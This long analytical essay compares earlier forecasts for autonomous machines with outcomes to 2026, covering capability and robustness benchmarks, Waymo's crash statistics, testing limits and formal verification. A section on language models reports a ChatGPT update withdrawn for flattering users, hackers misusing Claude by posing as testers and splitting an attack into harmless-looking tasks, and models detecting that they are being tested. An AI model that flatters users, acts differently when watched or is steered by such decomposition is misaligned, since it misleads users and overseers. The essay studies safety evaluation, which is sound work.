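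The near-term safeguards have fared much worse. Tools that prove properties of neural networks still work only on small ones, and most defences for language models lack provable guarantees, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The reasons that models give for their answers don't reveal how they reached them, either. As for trust, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that testers who try to provoke failures before a model's release regularly miss some, and it lists predictable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as unsolved. Physical machines do somewhat better on trust because their operators can keep them inside defined conditions. For example, a driverless taxi company can limit its cars to mapped districts and collect a safety record there.

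One way to test for a reversal is to compare each near-term safeguard with each long-term capability. A pair is reversed if the long-term capability has the higher status. Language-model systems have five such safeguards and six such capabilities, which makes 30 pairs. Of these, 24 are reversed, five are tied and one is as forecast. Physical machines have 45 pairs, of which 16 are reversed, 26 are tied and three are as forecast. The board's order was therefore only somewhat wrong for vehicles and robots, the systems it was thinking about, but badly wrong for language models. Raising both transparent logic and calibrated trust to "partly" for language models would reduce their reversed pairs only from 24 to 22.

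The standard for a "yes" is lower for capabilities than for safeguards. A model that solves most problems in a hard examination gets a "yes" for reasoning despite its mistakes, while a proof that covers most of a drone's behaviour gets a "no" because the remaining behaviour may cause a crash. This difference is part of what "capability" and "safeguard" mean, since people want safeguards for the rare cases in which a capable machine fails. Some of the reversal is therefore a matter of definition.

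Not all capabilities came early. The board expected agility and dexterity in the near term, but robots' hands are still a weak point. By 2026 legged robots could run and climb stairs, and factory robots could pick many kinds of parts, but a robot that could tidy any kitchen was not an ordinary product. For physical machines, four of the nine near-term capabilities score "yes" and none of the long-term ones do. The board therefore got the order of capabilities about right for the machines it knew.

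The board's study group was also less confident elsewhere in the study than in its table. In the chapter on trust, it warned that the reasoning of deep neural networks might take a "strikingly different path" from a person's, and it treated people's inability to observe, predict, direct or audit machines as a barrier to using them. It also left open whether a record explaining a machine's decisions would increase trust. These passages are hard to reconcile with a forecast of transparent decision logic in the near term.

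The forecast makes more sense for machines built from explicit rules. People can read such a machine's logic, but it would need an enormous number of rules to reason generally. The near-term entry for explicit and testable knowledge suggests that the study group expected at least some progress by this route. Deep learning instead produced broad abilities without such knowledge.

### The perception barrier in civil aviation

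Two years earlier, the National Research Council committee on civil aviation had come closer to the right order. It listed "sensing, perception, and cognition" among eight technology barriers and thought weak perception fundamentally limited how far aircraft could operate without people. But the four barriers it considered particularly challenging were certification, decision-making by adaptive or nondeterministic systems, trust in such systems, and verification and validation. All four concern assurance, so the committee seems to have expected assurance to be the harder part.

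The committee described the perception barrier as a series of increasingly difficult tasks. Software could fairly easily detect that something was at a certain place. Identifying it as a building or a vehicle was much harder, and working out what it meant for the flight, for instance that it was a landing pad or conflicting traffic, was harder still. Predicting what the object would do next was hardest. The committee also considered letting aircraft pool their sensor data, but warned that communication delays and interference could make the combined picture less precise.

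A fatal accident in March 2018 followed this sequence closely. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her, discarded her earlier movements each time, and never correctly predicted her path. The investigators also blamed the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months, so the verdict on the perception barrier is "held back use" for machines that act physically.

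Perception has improved much since then, though understanding of whole scenes is still uneven. *Moment-Video* (2026) tested whether AI models could answer questions about brief events in videos. The best open-weight model, Kimi-2.6, scored 24.9%. A stronger commercial model, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored between about 31% and 50% on three of the question types. Removing the video lowered the scores of six models by 9 to 21 points, so they were using the pictures to some extent. The test concentrates on moments that are easy to miss, so it probably understates how well models understand everyday scenes.

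The verdict on the perception barrier for language-model systems is "has not arisen". People type or paste in the information most of these systems need, and weak video understanding did not stop their spread.

### What machine-learning researchers expected

The board's study group gave no probabilities in its table, but researchers gave some in a survey at almost the same time. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied between May and June 2016. The survey assigned each of 32 milestones to a random group of at least 24 respondents.

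The survey used two question formats. Some respondents gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within set numbers of years. The two formats produced different forecasts, though logically they should have matched. For example, Levermore (2023), who later scored the milestones, notes that respondents gave a computer-written song good enough for the top forty a 50% chance within ten years in one format, but only a 27.5% chance in the other. Grace and colleagues averaged the two formats.

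Wording mattered even more for long-range forecasts. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was instead about machines that could take over every occupation, the figure was 122 years. Müller and Bostrom had used a less demanding definition in an earlier survey, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked in 2012 and 2013 about a machine able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and respondents put even odds on it around 2040 to 2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060 and had brought forward their forecasts for several nearer milestones. None of these long-range dates has passed, so the nearer milestones are a better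 test.

| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Years until even odds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | Met by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 5.6 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft 2 | 6 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 | Met by February 2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 9.6 | Met soon after February 2023 |
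| Explain its own moves in games | 10.2 | Met by February 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems that it chose itself | 43.4 | Largely met in 2026 |

The respondents judged the overall pace of progress well. Their probabilities implied that about nine of the 32 milestones would be met by February 2023, and Levermore judged that ten had been. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Making every forecast 1.5 times later or earlier gave worse scores, of about 0.27 and 0.29.

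The respondents were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would be met, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. In Levermore's figures, eight milestones had at least even odds of being met within five and a half years. Four were met, and the other four, three computer games and folding laundry, were not. Six others were met earlier than expected: generating video, transcribing speech, writing Python, answering two kinds of open question, and explaining moves in a game. Levermore concluded that text generation and coding had moved faster than the respondents expected, and games and robotics more slowly. The survey asked what would be feasible if a well-funded laboratory tried, so some of the game milestones may have been missed only because laboratories lost interest.

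The largest errors came in mathematics. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2025 that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, about 25 years before the date by which respondents in 2016 gave AI even odds of succeeding at the contest. In January 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the time of *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a few months later, AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems and the newsletter's writer had largely given up the prediction. The 2016 respondents had expected AI to do this kind of work routinely by around 2059.

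Explaining moves in games is the only one of the 32 milestones that resembles a safeguard. It came early, but the test was easy. The explanation had to feel "concise and complete to a layman" but did not have to match how the machine chose its move, so a program could pass by inventing a convincing reason. The milestone therefore offers little support for the board's forecast of transparent decision logic.

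Grace and colleagues also asked about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 39% of respondents thought it pointed to an important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet 63% considered the problem less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field, and only a third considered it harder. Many apparently believed that safety work could wait, which was reasonable if they expected general reasoning to be decades away.

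### Four benchmarks and a forecast for each

A better comparison needs numerical forecasts for both capability and safety. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. About 60 to 70 people took part through the forecasting company Hypermind, predicting the best score any system would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years. Three benchmarks measured capability. The fourth measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after an attacker had slightly altered the images to cause mistakes.

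| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above 97% on a 500-question subset |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice examinations | 57.1% | 67.5% | MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, is above 87% |
| Something-Something v2 | Naming actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Still in use for research |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | Recognising objects despite an attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | 73.7%, from a 2024 model |

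All three capability scores were higher than forecast, and the robustness score was lower. The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals, while the other two fell inside. The robustness score was less than four points below the forecast, a small gap that is easy to overinterpret.

The size of the surprise on MATH was partly luck, because Google's Minerva, the language model that scored 50.3%, came out on the day the forecast closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. The next year's result removed most of the doubt that the forecasters had underestimated progress. They had predicted 21% for June 2023, and the best score was 69.6% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*).

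The forecasters may not have tried very hard, because the prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express on some questions. But better-motivated people made similar mistakes. In a separate tournament in 2022, "superforecasters", who have strong records on general questions, at first gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024. They had not taken Minerva into account. AI specialists did better. Steinhardt also published personal forecasts for June 2023, and both results fell comfortably within the predicted ranges.

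By 2025, forecasters had mostly corrected their earlier tendency to underestimate progress in AI capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. They did worst on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

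Robustness has meanwhile advanced slowly. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, a well-known model from 2018 classifies 44.0% of altered pictures correctly, one from March 2021 classifies 66.6%, and the leader, from 2024, classifies 73.7%. An ordinary network gets 94.8% of the unaltered pictures right and none of the altered ones. The forecast for June 2022 was 70.4%, which no model passed until 2023. The 2024 model was still in first place when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) compared results on the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) collected 98 robust models for this test, and none was published after 2024. Researchers may have moved to other problems, so the unchanged record doesn't prove that nobody could do better.

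It is harder to say where the video benchmark fits in this order. Researchers still use it to test whether a model can distinguish throwing an object from pretending to throw it, as in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026). Its continued use suggests that video recognition progressed more slowly than mathematics, even though both are capabilities.

### Why did safeguards lag behind?

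Perhaps capabilities only seem to have arrived first because they are easier to measure. A computer can mark thousands of mathematics answers in minutes, but there is no agreed measure of whether a user trusts a system to the right degree. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes a widening gap between how fast AI is progressing and people's ability to measure and manage it. Similarly, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since robustness research turned from simple image classifiers to language models.

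Poor measurement can't be the whole explanation, because progress on CIFAR-10 was slow even though it has had a clear definition of robustness and a standard set of attacks for years. The same paper calls such tests "toy" problems and says they remain largely unsolved.

Money probably mattered too. The Defense Science Board cited an estimate that Japanese and American companies invested more than $2 billion in autonomous systems in 2014. That was more than thirteen times the Pentagon's autonomy research budget for the 2015 fiscal year, only part of which was for testing. The board also warned that companies rarely faced intelligent opponents trying to defeat their products, so the armed forces could not rely on them to solve that problem.

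That changed with chatbots, whose users constantly try to get around their restrictions. Companies now have a commercial reason to resist attacks. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, researchers published more than 400 papers on attacking language models and more than 200 on defending them between 2023 and 2025. Paper counts are a crude measure of spending, but with this many papers, simple neglect is a weak explanation for the recent lack of progress.

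The best-supported explanation is that more data and computing power improved capabilities much more than safeguards. Steinhardt had predicted that larger models would account for most of the gains on MMLU, and they did. However, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger language models were not consistently more robust.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that for existing methods to match people on attacked CIFAR-10 images with more computing power alone, they would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced processors. People scored only about 90%, because some attacks changed an image so much that its original label no longer fitted. Existing methods therefore trailed people by about 16 points, although they fell about 26 points short of a perfect score.

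The effects of scale and money are hard to separate, because companies had good reason to spend on whatever improved predictably with spending. The evidence on scale also comes mainly from robustness, which is only one kind of safeguard. Larger models might help engineers write specifications or look for faults, even if the models are no easier to make robust.

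## Did the number of possible situations make testing the bottleneck?

Testers usually build confidence in a machine by trying it in the situations it will meet. The roadmaps questioned whether this could work for autonomous systems, because even a simple task involves far more situations than anyone can try.

Suppose fifteen factors affect how well a survey drone avoids other aircraft, such as wind, cloud, the height of the sun, and the size and speed of the other aircraft. If each factor has only four levels, such as no wind, light wind, strong wind and gusts, there are 4¹⁵ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A simulator that ran one combination a second would take 34 years, and real flights of ten minutes each would take more than 20,000 years. Every extra factor multiplies the total by four. The order of encounters matters too, because a drone that has just dodged a helicopter may be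 badly placed to dodge a glider, and two encounters in a row give about 10¹⁸ combinations.

Engineers call this growth state-space explosion, where the state space is the set of all situations and internal conditions a system can be in. Ordinary software has the same problem, but an engineer can often read the program and rule out most of the factors. For example, a rule that uses only the distance to the nearest aircraft doesn't need to be tested under different sky colors. Engineers can't rule out factors this way for a neural network that works from camera images, because any pixel may affect the result.

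### What the roadmaps recommended instead

Haugh and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the Pentagon needed "far more efficient and more intrusive testing" of machine decisions. They used "intrusive" to mean that testers should look inside the software instead of only comparing inputs with outputs. The main candidates for making testing more efficient were statistical test design, simulation and adversarial testing.

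Statistical test design gets as much information as possible from a small number of trials. With fifteen factors at four levels each, there are 1,680 possible pairs of levels, such as strong wind with low sun. A few dozen well-chosen flights can include every pair at least once, so they will probably expose a fault that needs only two conditions. A fault that needs four particular conditions at once is much harder to catch, because it occurs in only one combination out of 256. Thirty randomly chosen flights would miss it about 89% of the time. Haugh and colleagues therefore thought that traditional designs could not show that disastrous failures were rare enough, at least in very large state spaces where a small change in conditions can greatly change the machine's behavior.

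Haugh and colleagues' example of adversarial testing was the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, a prototype that runs a vehicle's real decision-making software in a virtual world. The tool runs a scenario, scores the result, and uses an optimisation program to find further scenarios where the vehicle does badly or where a small change makes a large difference. If a simulated drone avoids a glider when the sun is 12 degrees above the horizon but hits it at 11, testers should focus their real flights on those conditions. They then use the flight results to correct the simulator. Haugh and colleagues also suggested using machine learning to make the virtual environment steadily better at causing the vehicle to fail.

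This kind of search finds failures but doesn't show how often they will happen. Haugh and colleagues say that a drone that fails only in heavy rain at −40°C has a weakness "we can live with". For more plausible conditions, somebody has to estimate how common they are, and that estimate may be little better than a guess.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

The best-known calculation of the testing problem comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013.

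Let λ be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for small λ is very close to e^(−λn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than λ, testers need enough miles that a fleet with rate λ would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

e^(−λn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, and dividing that by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

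That figure is a minimum, because it allows no deaths at all. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far longer. The margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so testers would have to observe 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. To show an improvement on human drivers, they need

n = λₐ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λₐ))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λₐ the lower rate of the cars. The number 1.645 gives 95% confidence, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For cars that are 20% safer, this comes to about 11 billion miles. For cars that are only 5% safer, it is 215 billion.

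| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale. They recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even with these.

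The estimate of billions of miles is based on the assumption that driverless cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% lower than the human one, it would have an 87% chance of passing the test within about 580 million miles, according to an exact calculation with the same benchmark. That is still a lot of driving, but a large taxi company can do it.

### Waymo's record

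Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has by far the longest public record. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. The total three months earlier was a little over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the cars were adding about four million miles a week. At that rate, they would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in early July. Including miles from its newer cities, Waymo had probably passed that figure already.

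Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same places. Its own crash data come from federally required reports, and the human data come from state police records. The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone.

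Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile for both driverless cars and human drivers, because counting crashes can make the human drivers look safer by comparison. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles. A driverless car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of those drivers.

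| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The bottom row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Even with so few crashes, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that wide. The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

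A smaller outside study found a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicate records and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the two rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

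The benefit varied by city. The IIHS researchers found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where they had few miles of data. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes and different years, and the IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes were worth reporting. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat any single percentage as the size of the benefit.

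The same comparison can't be made for Waymo's competitors, because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The favourable evidence therefore covers only Waymo's cars, and a company with a poor record would have little reason to publish its mileage.

### What the record can't yet show about deaths

At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. With so few expected, a fleet would need to have no deaths over that distance to show that it was safer, and even cars 80% safer than people would have a 45% chance of at least one.

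Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. On 19 January 2025 an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla hit the line of stopped cars at 98 miles an hour. The crash killed a person in another car, which was pushed into the Waymo. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). One death raises the mileage needed for 95% confidence from 275 million to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million.

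A scorer who excludes crashes in which a Waymo was stationary must also exclude similar crashes from the human benchmark, which includes blameless drivers who were waiting at red lights. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that serious mistakes by other drivers explained many of the crashes, and that Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always ones of excessive caution, such as stopping on a freeway. This is useful evidence about causes, but it can't be turned into a death rate without an equally careful review of human crashes.

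The benchmark of 1.09 is also a poor comparison. It covers the whole country, including freeways and motorcycles, and it counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. The safety researcher Phil Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that new cars are much safer than the average car on American roads, which is about twelve years old. If the fair benchmark were half as high, the minimum would double to 550 million miles. The age of the cars seems to matter little for insurance claims, at least. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

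Kalra and Paddock's formula also treats the fleet as one machine with a constant failure rate, but Waymo has changed its software and sensors many times. A strict tester would count only the current version's miles and might have to start again after every important update. Waymo pools all its driverless miles, arguing that smaller samples would weaken the comparison.

Critics have used the same small numbers to argue the opposite case. In a 2026 report, Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Andrew Miller rejects the claim in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (2026) and notes that the San Francisco crash makes up a third of the statistical case. If so, the case rests on three crashes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost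 three times as high. Comparing Waymo with professional drivers still makes sense for a city that may soon replace them, but Waymo says nobody publishes the data needed to do it properly.

In January 2026, David Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open and that cities had better ways to prevent fatal crashes anyway. The evidence on injuries is now strong enough to answer the question in the places where Waymo drives. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) stress that those places are city roads the company has already mapped. The question is still open for deaths, and Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

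### Release came before proof

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. A comparison its researchers published in 2024 covered 7.1 million driverless miles, less than 3% of Kalra and Paddock's minimum mileage for assessing death rates. Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could drive hundreds of millions of miles before release. Waymo got its miles by carrying passengers, and by June 2026 it had nearly 4,000 cars doing so.

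Staged release replaced advance proof of safety. It limits how many people are affected by a fault that appears early. In July 2026 Waymo was about to start driverless trips for its employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with the public to follow. In Dallas and Houston, it had opened to people on a waiting list in February, and it opened to everyone in August. Waymo adds freeways after ordinary streets, and it first drives new types of car with a specialist on board.

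Less severe crashes supplied much of the evidence at each stage. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a fleet can show a good injury record within a few million miles. Using that record to predict deaths assumes that whatever prevents less severe crashes also prevents fatal ones. That may not hold for a machine that nearly always drives carefully but very occasionally does something no person would do. Waymo's results are reassuring on this point, because its advantage over human drivers is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general.

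Rare combinations of events have still caught companies unprepared. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and General Motors gave up the taxi business a year later. Any list of test conditions would have included pedestrians, other drivers and pulling over after a crash, but what mattered here was the order in which they came together.

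Waymo also had unexpected trouble with road works, a common hazard, after its cars had driven well over 200 million miles. In *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, Daniel Miller (2026) reported in June that the company had issued a recall because several of its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

The verdict for machines that act physically is "held back use", but in a weaker sense than the roadmaps probably meant. The difficulty of testing limited driverless cars to a few mapped cities for years and slowed each expansion, but the cars went into service before anyone had solved the problem.

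### Language models have no mapped district

A driverless taxi has an operating domain, which is the set of streets, speeds and weather conditions its developer allows it to work in. The app can reject requests for trips outside it. A general-purpose language model has no comparable boundary. People use the same model to translate a poem, check a contract and plan a drone flight, and its developer learns about many of these uses only after release.

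The number of possible inputs is also far larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far more meaningful ones than a tester could try. The reply may also depend on everything earlier in the conversation and on any documents or software tools the user has connected.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one reply in a million is harmful, a developer using Kalra and Paddock's formula needs about three million harmless replies in a row. This is more practical than the equivalent test for cars because computers can produce replies quickly. But a crash can be detected from a dented bumper or a deployed airbag, whereas somebody has to decide which replies count as failures. The three million requests must also resemble the ones people will make later, and attackers prevent this by reusing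 and sharing any wording that works. Even a failure rate of one in a million would mean a thousand harmful replies a day if people sent a billion messages daily.

Developers adopted several partial substitutes for testing every situation. The most common were benchmarks, which sample only the situations their makers thought of, and whose answers can leak into a later model's training data. Some models can also detect that they are being tested.

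In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour before release. OpenAI had more than fifty outside experts do this with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, about seven months after training it. Ethan Perez and colleagues automated the process at DeepMind in 2022. One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot answered them, and a third program found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Haugh and colleagues wanted something close to this for vehicles, with a hostile environment in place of the questioning model.

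Staged release also came early. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse before releasing the next. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and in effect limited its operating domain only after long conversations had produced hostile or bizarre replies. It first allowed users five questions per conversation, then raised the limit step by step.

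Monitoring after release catches some of what these methods miss. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, although the company's tests and small trials had looked good. Later that year Anthropic found that hackers had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers had posed as security testers and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Testing each task separately would not have revealed the danger, just as testing the Cruise car with pedestrians and emergency stops separately would not have prepared it for the two together.

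For language-model systems, the verdict is "caused harm without holding back use". Testing delayed GPT-4 by only months, and companies later released models to hundreds of millions of people without any failure-rate estimate comparable to Waymo's.

### Were the recommended remedies adopted?

| Remedy | Machines that act physically | Language-model systems |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Adopted | Partly adopted |
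| Statistical test design | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Adversarial test generation | Partly adopted | Adopted |
| Pilot studies and staged release | Adopted | Adopted |

Simulation has become routine for driverless cars. In one study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This provides some evidence about fatal crashes without putting anyone at risk, though it depends on how realistically the simulated road users react. Developers of language models also use simulated users and practice versions of websites and computer systems, but they have nothing like road maps and physical laws from which to build a general simulator.

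Most of the evidence on military machines is advice about how to test them. The 2025 guidebook from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering lists simulation and statistical test design among its three overarching methods. It also has a section on automated searches for outliers and performance boundaries, the approach used by the Range Adversarial Planning Tool. Because there is so little evidence that testers use these methods, statistical design and adversarial testing score only "partly adopted". Statistical design gets the same score for language models, because some tests systematically vary a question's wording or language but most benchmarks are just collections of questions.

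None of these methods removed the need to learn from real use. A simulator contains only the kinds of road closure that somebody has thought to model, and an adversarial search can find failures only among the factors its designers gave it. Both make it easier to explore situations that developers already know about. The recall over construction sites suggests that, even after hundreds of millions of miles, a company's cars can still meet situations on ordinary streets that its testing has not prepared them for.

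## Did formal verification fail to scale, or was writing the specification the harder part?

Testing always leaves most situations untried, so formal methods aim for proofs that hold for every case in a model of the system. For example, a proof could show that a survey drone's software never commands a turn towards an aircraft it has detected, whatever the distance, wind or speed, while test flights past a thousand helicopters would cover only some of those conditions.

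Engineers in the 2010s routinely used formal methods to design computer chips, but seldom to check autonomous machines. Some experts thought proofs would be too difficult and expensive for large or learned systems. Others thought the proofs were manageable but that hardly anyone could say precisely enough what to prove.

### Two explanations for the shortage of proofs

Proofs suit narrow requirements. Haugh and colleagues gave the example of a weapon that must never fire while its turret is turning. They also named three limits of the methods available in 2018. The techniques worked only on fairly small projects or state spaces. Some desirable properties could not be proved, and others reduced performance. Any change to the system could also invalidate the proofs. Jonathan How, an aerospace engineer at MIT, had raised the problem of cost in a 2015 editorial.

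Kristin Rozier was the main advocate of the view that specification was the harder part. In *Specification* (2016), she called it arguably the biggest bottleneck in checking autonomous systems. When her team analysed a design for automated air traffic control, people spent more than 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the computer checked them in less than ten. A larger study took over 1,000 person-hours of preparation and about 135 hours of computing for 1,620 checks, an average of five minutes of computing per check. The preparation times overstate the work of specification alone, because the inputs also included a model of how the system operated.

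A specification can also have a flaw that a successful proof does not reveal. Suppose a drone must turn away whenever it detects an aircraft within one kilometre. A drone with a broken detector satisfies this rule because it never detects anything. Specialists call this vacuity. Rozier described tools that look for it, and others that check whether a set of requirements is contradictory or impossible for any machine to meet.

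Learned systems make all three of a verifier's inputs harder to write. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists these inputs as a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and a property Φ. The verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. For a self-driving car, nobody can list every feature of rush-hour traffic that belongs in E, and S includes a network with thousands of learned parameters or more. It is also unclear what Φ should be for a component that distinguishes people from other objects.

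In their 2017 revision, Seshia and colleagues wrote that learned components are difficult to specify formally, and that doing so might be impossible for tasks that resemble the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person. They advised engineers to specify the behaviour of the whole machine instead. For example, engineers can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object without specifying what its learned parts must do. Their 2022 update still listed specification among the main challenges.

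Both explanations may be partly right, but they lead to different forecasts. If proofs are the bottleneck, making them easier should produce many more guarantees about autonomous systems, whereas if specification is the bottleneck, it should help mainly where people already agree on what to prove. AI has recently made many proofs much easier to produce, so we can now compare these forecasts with what happened.

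### A proof about a very small network

Consider a neural network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The ReLU function leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Suppose the specification is that y must never exceed 1.2. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many possible inputs.

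The quickest method, interval bounds, computes the range of each unit separately. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because computing the ranges separately leaves out the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be large at once.

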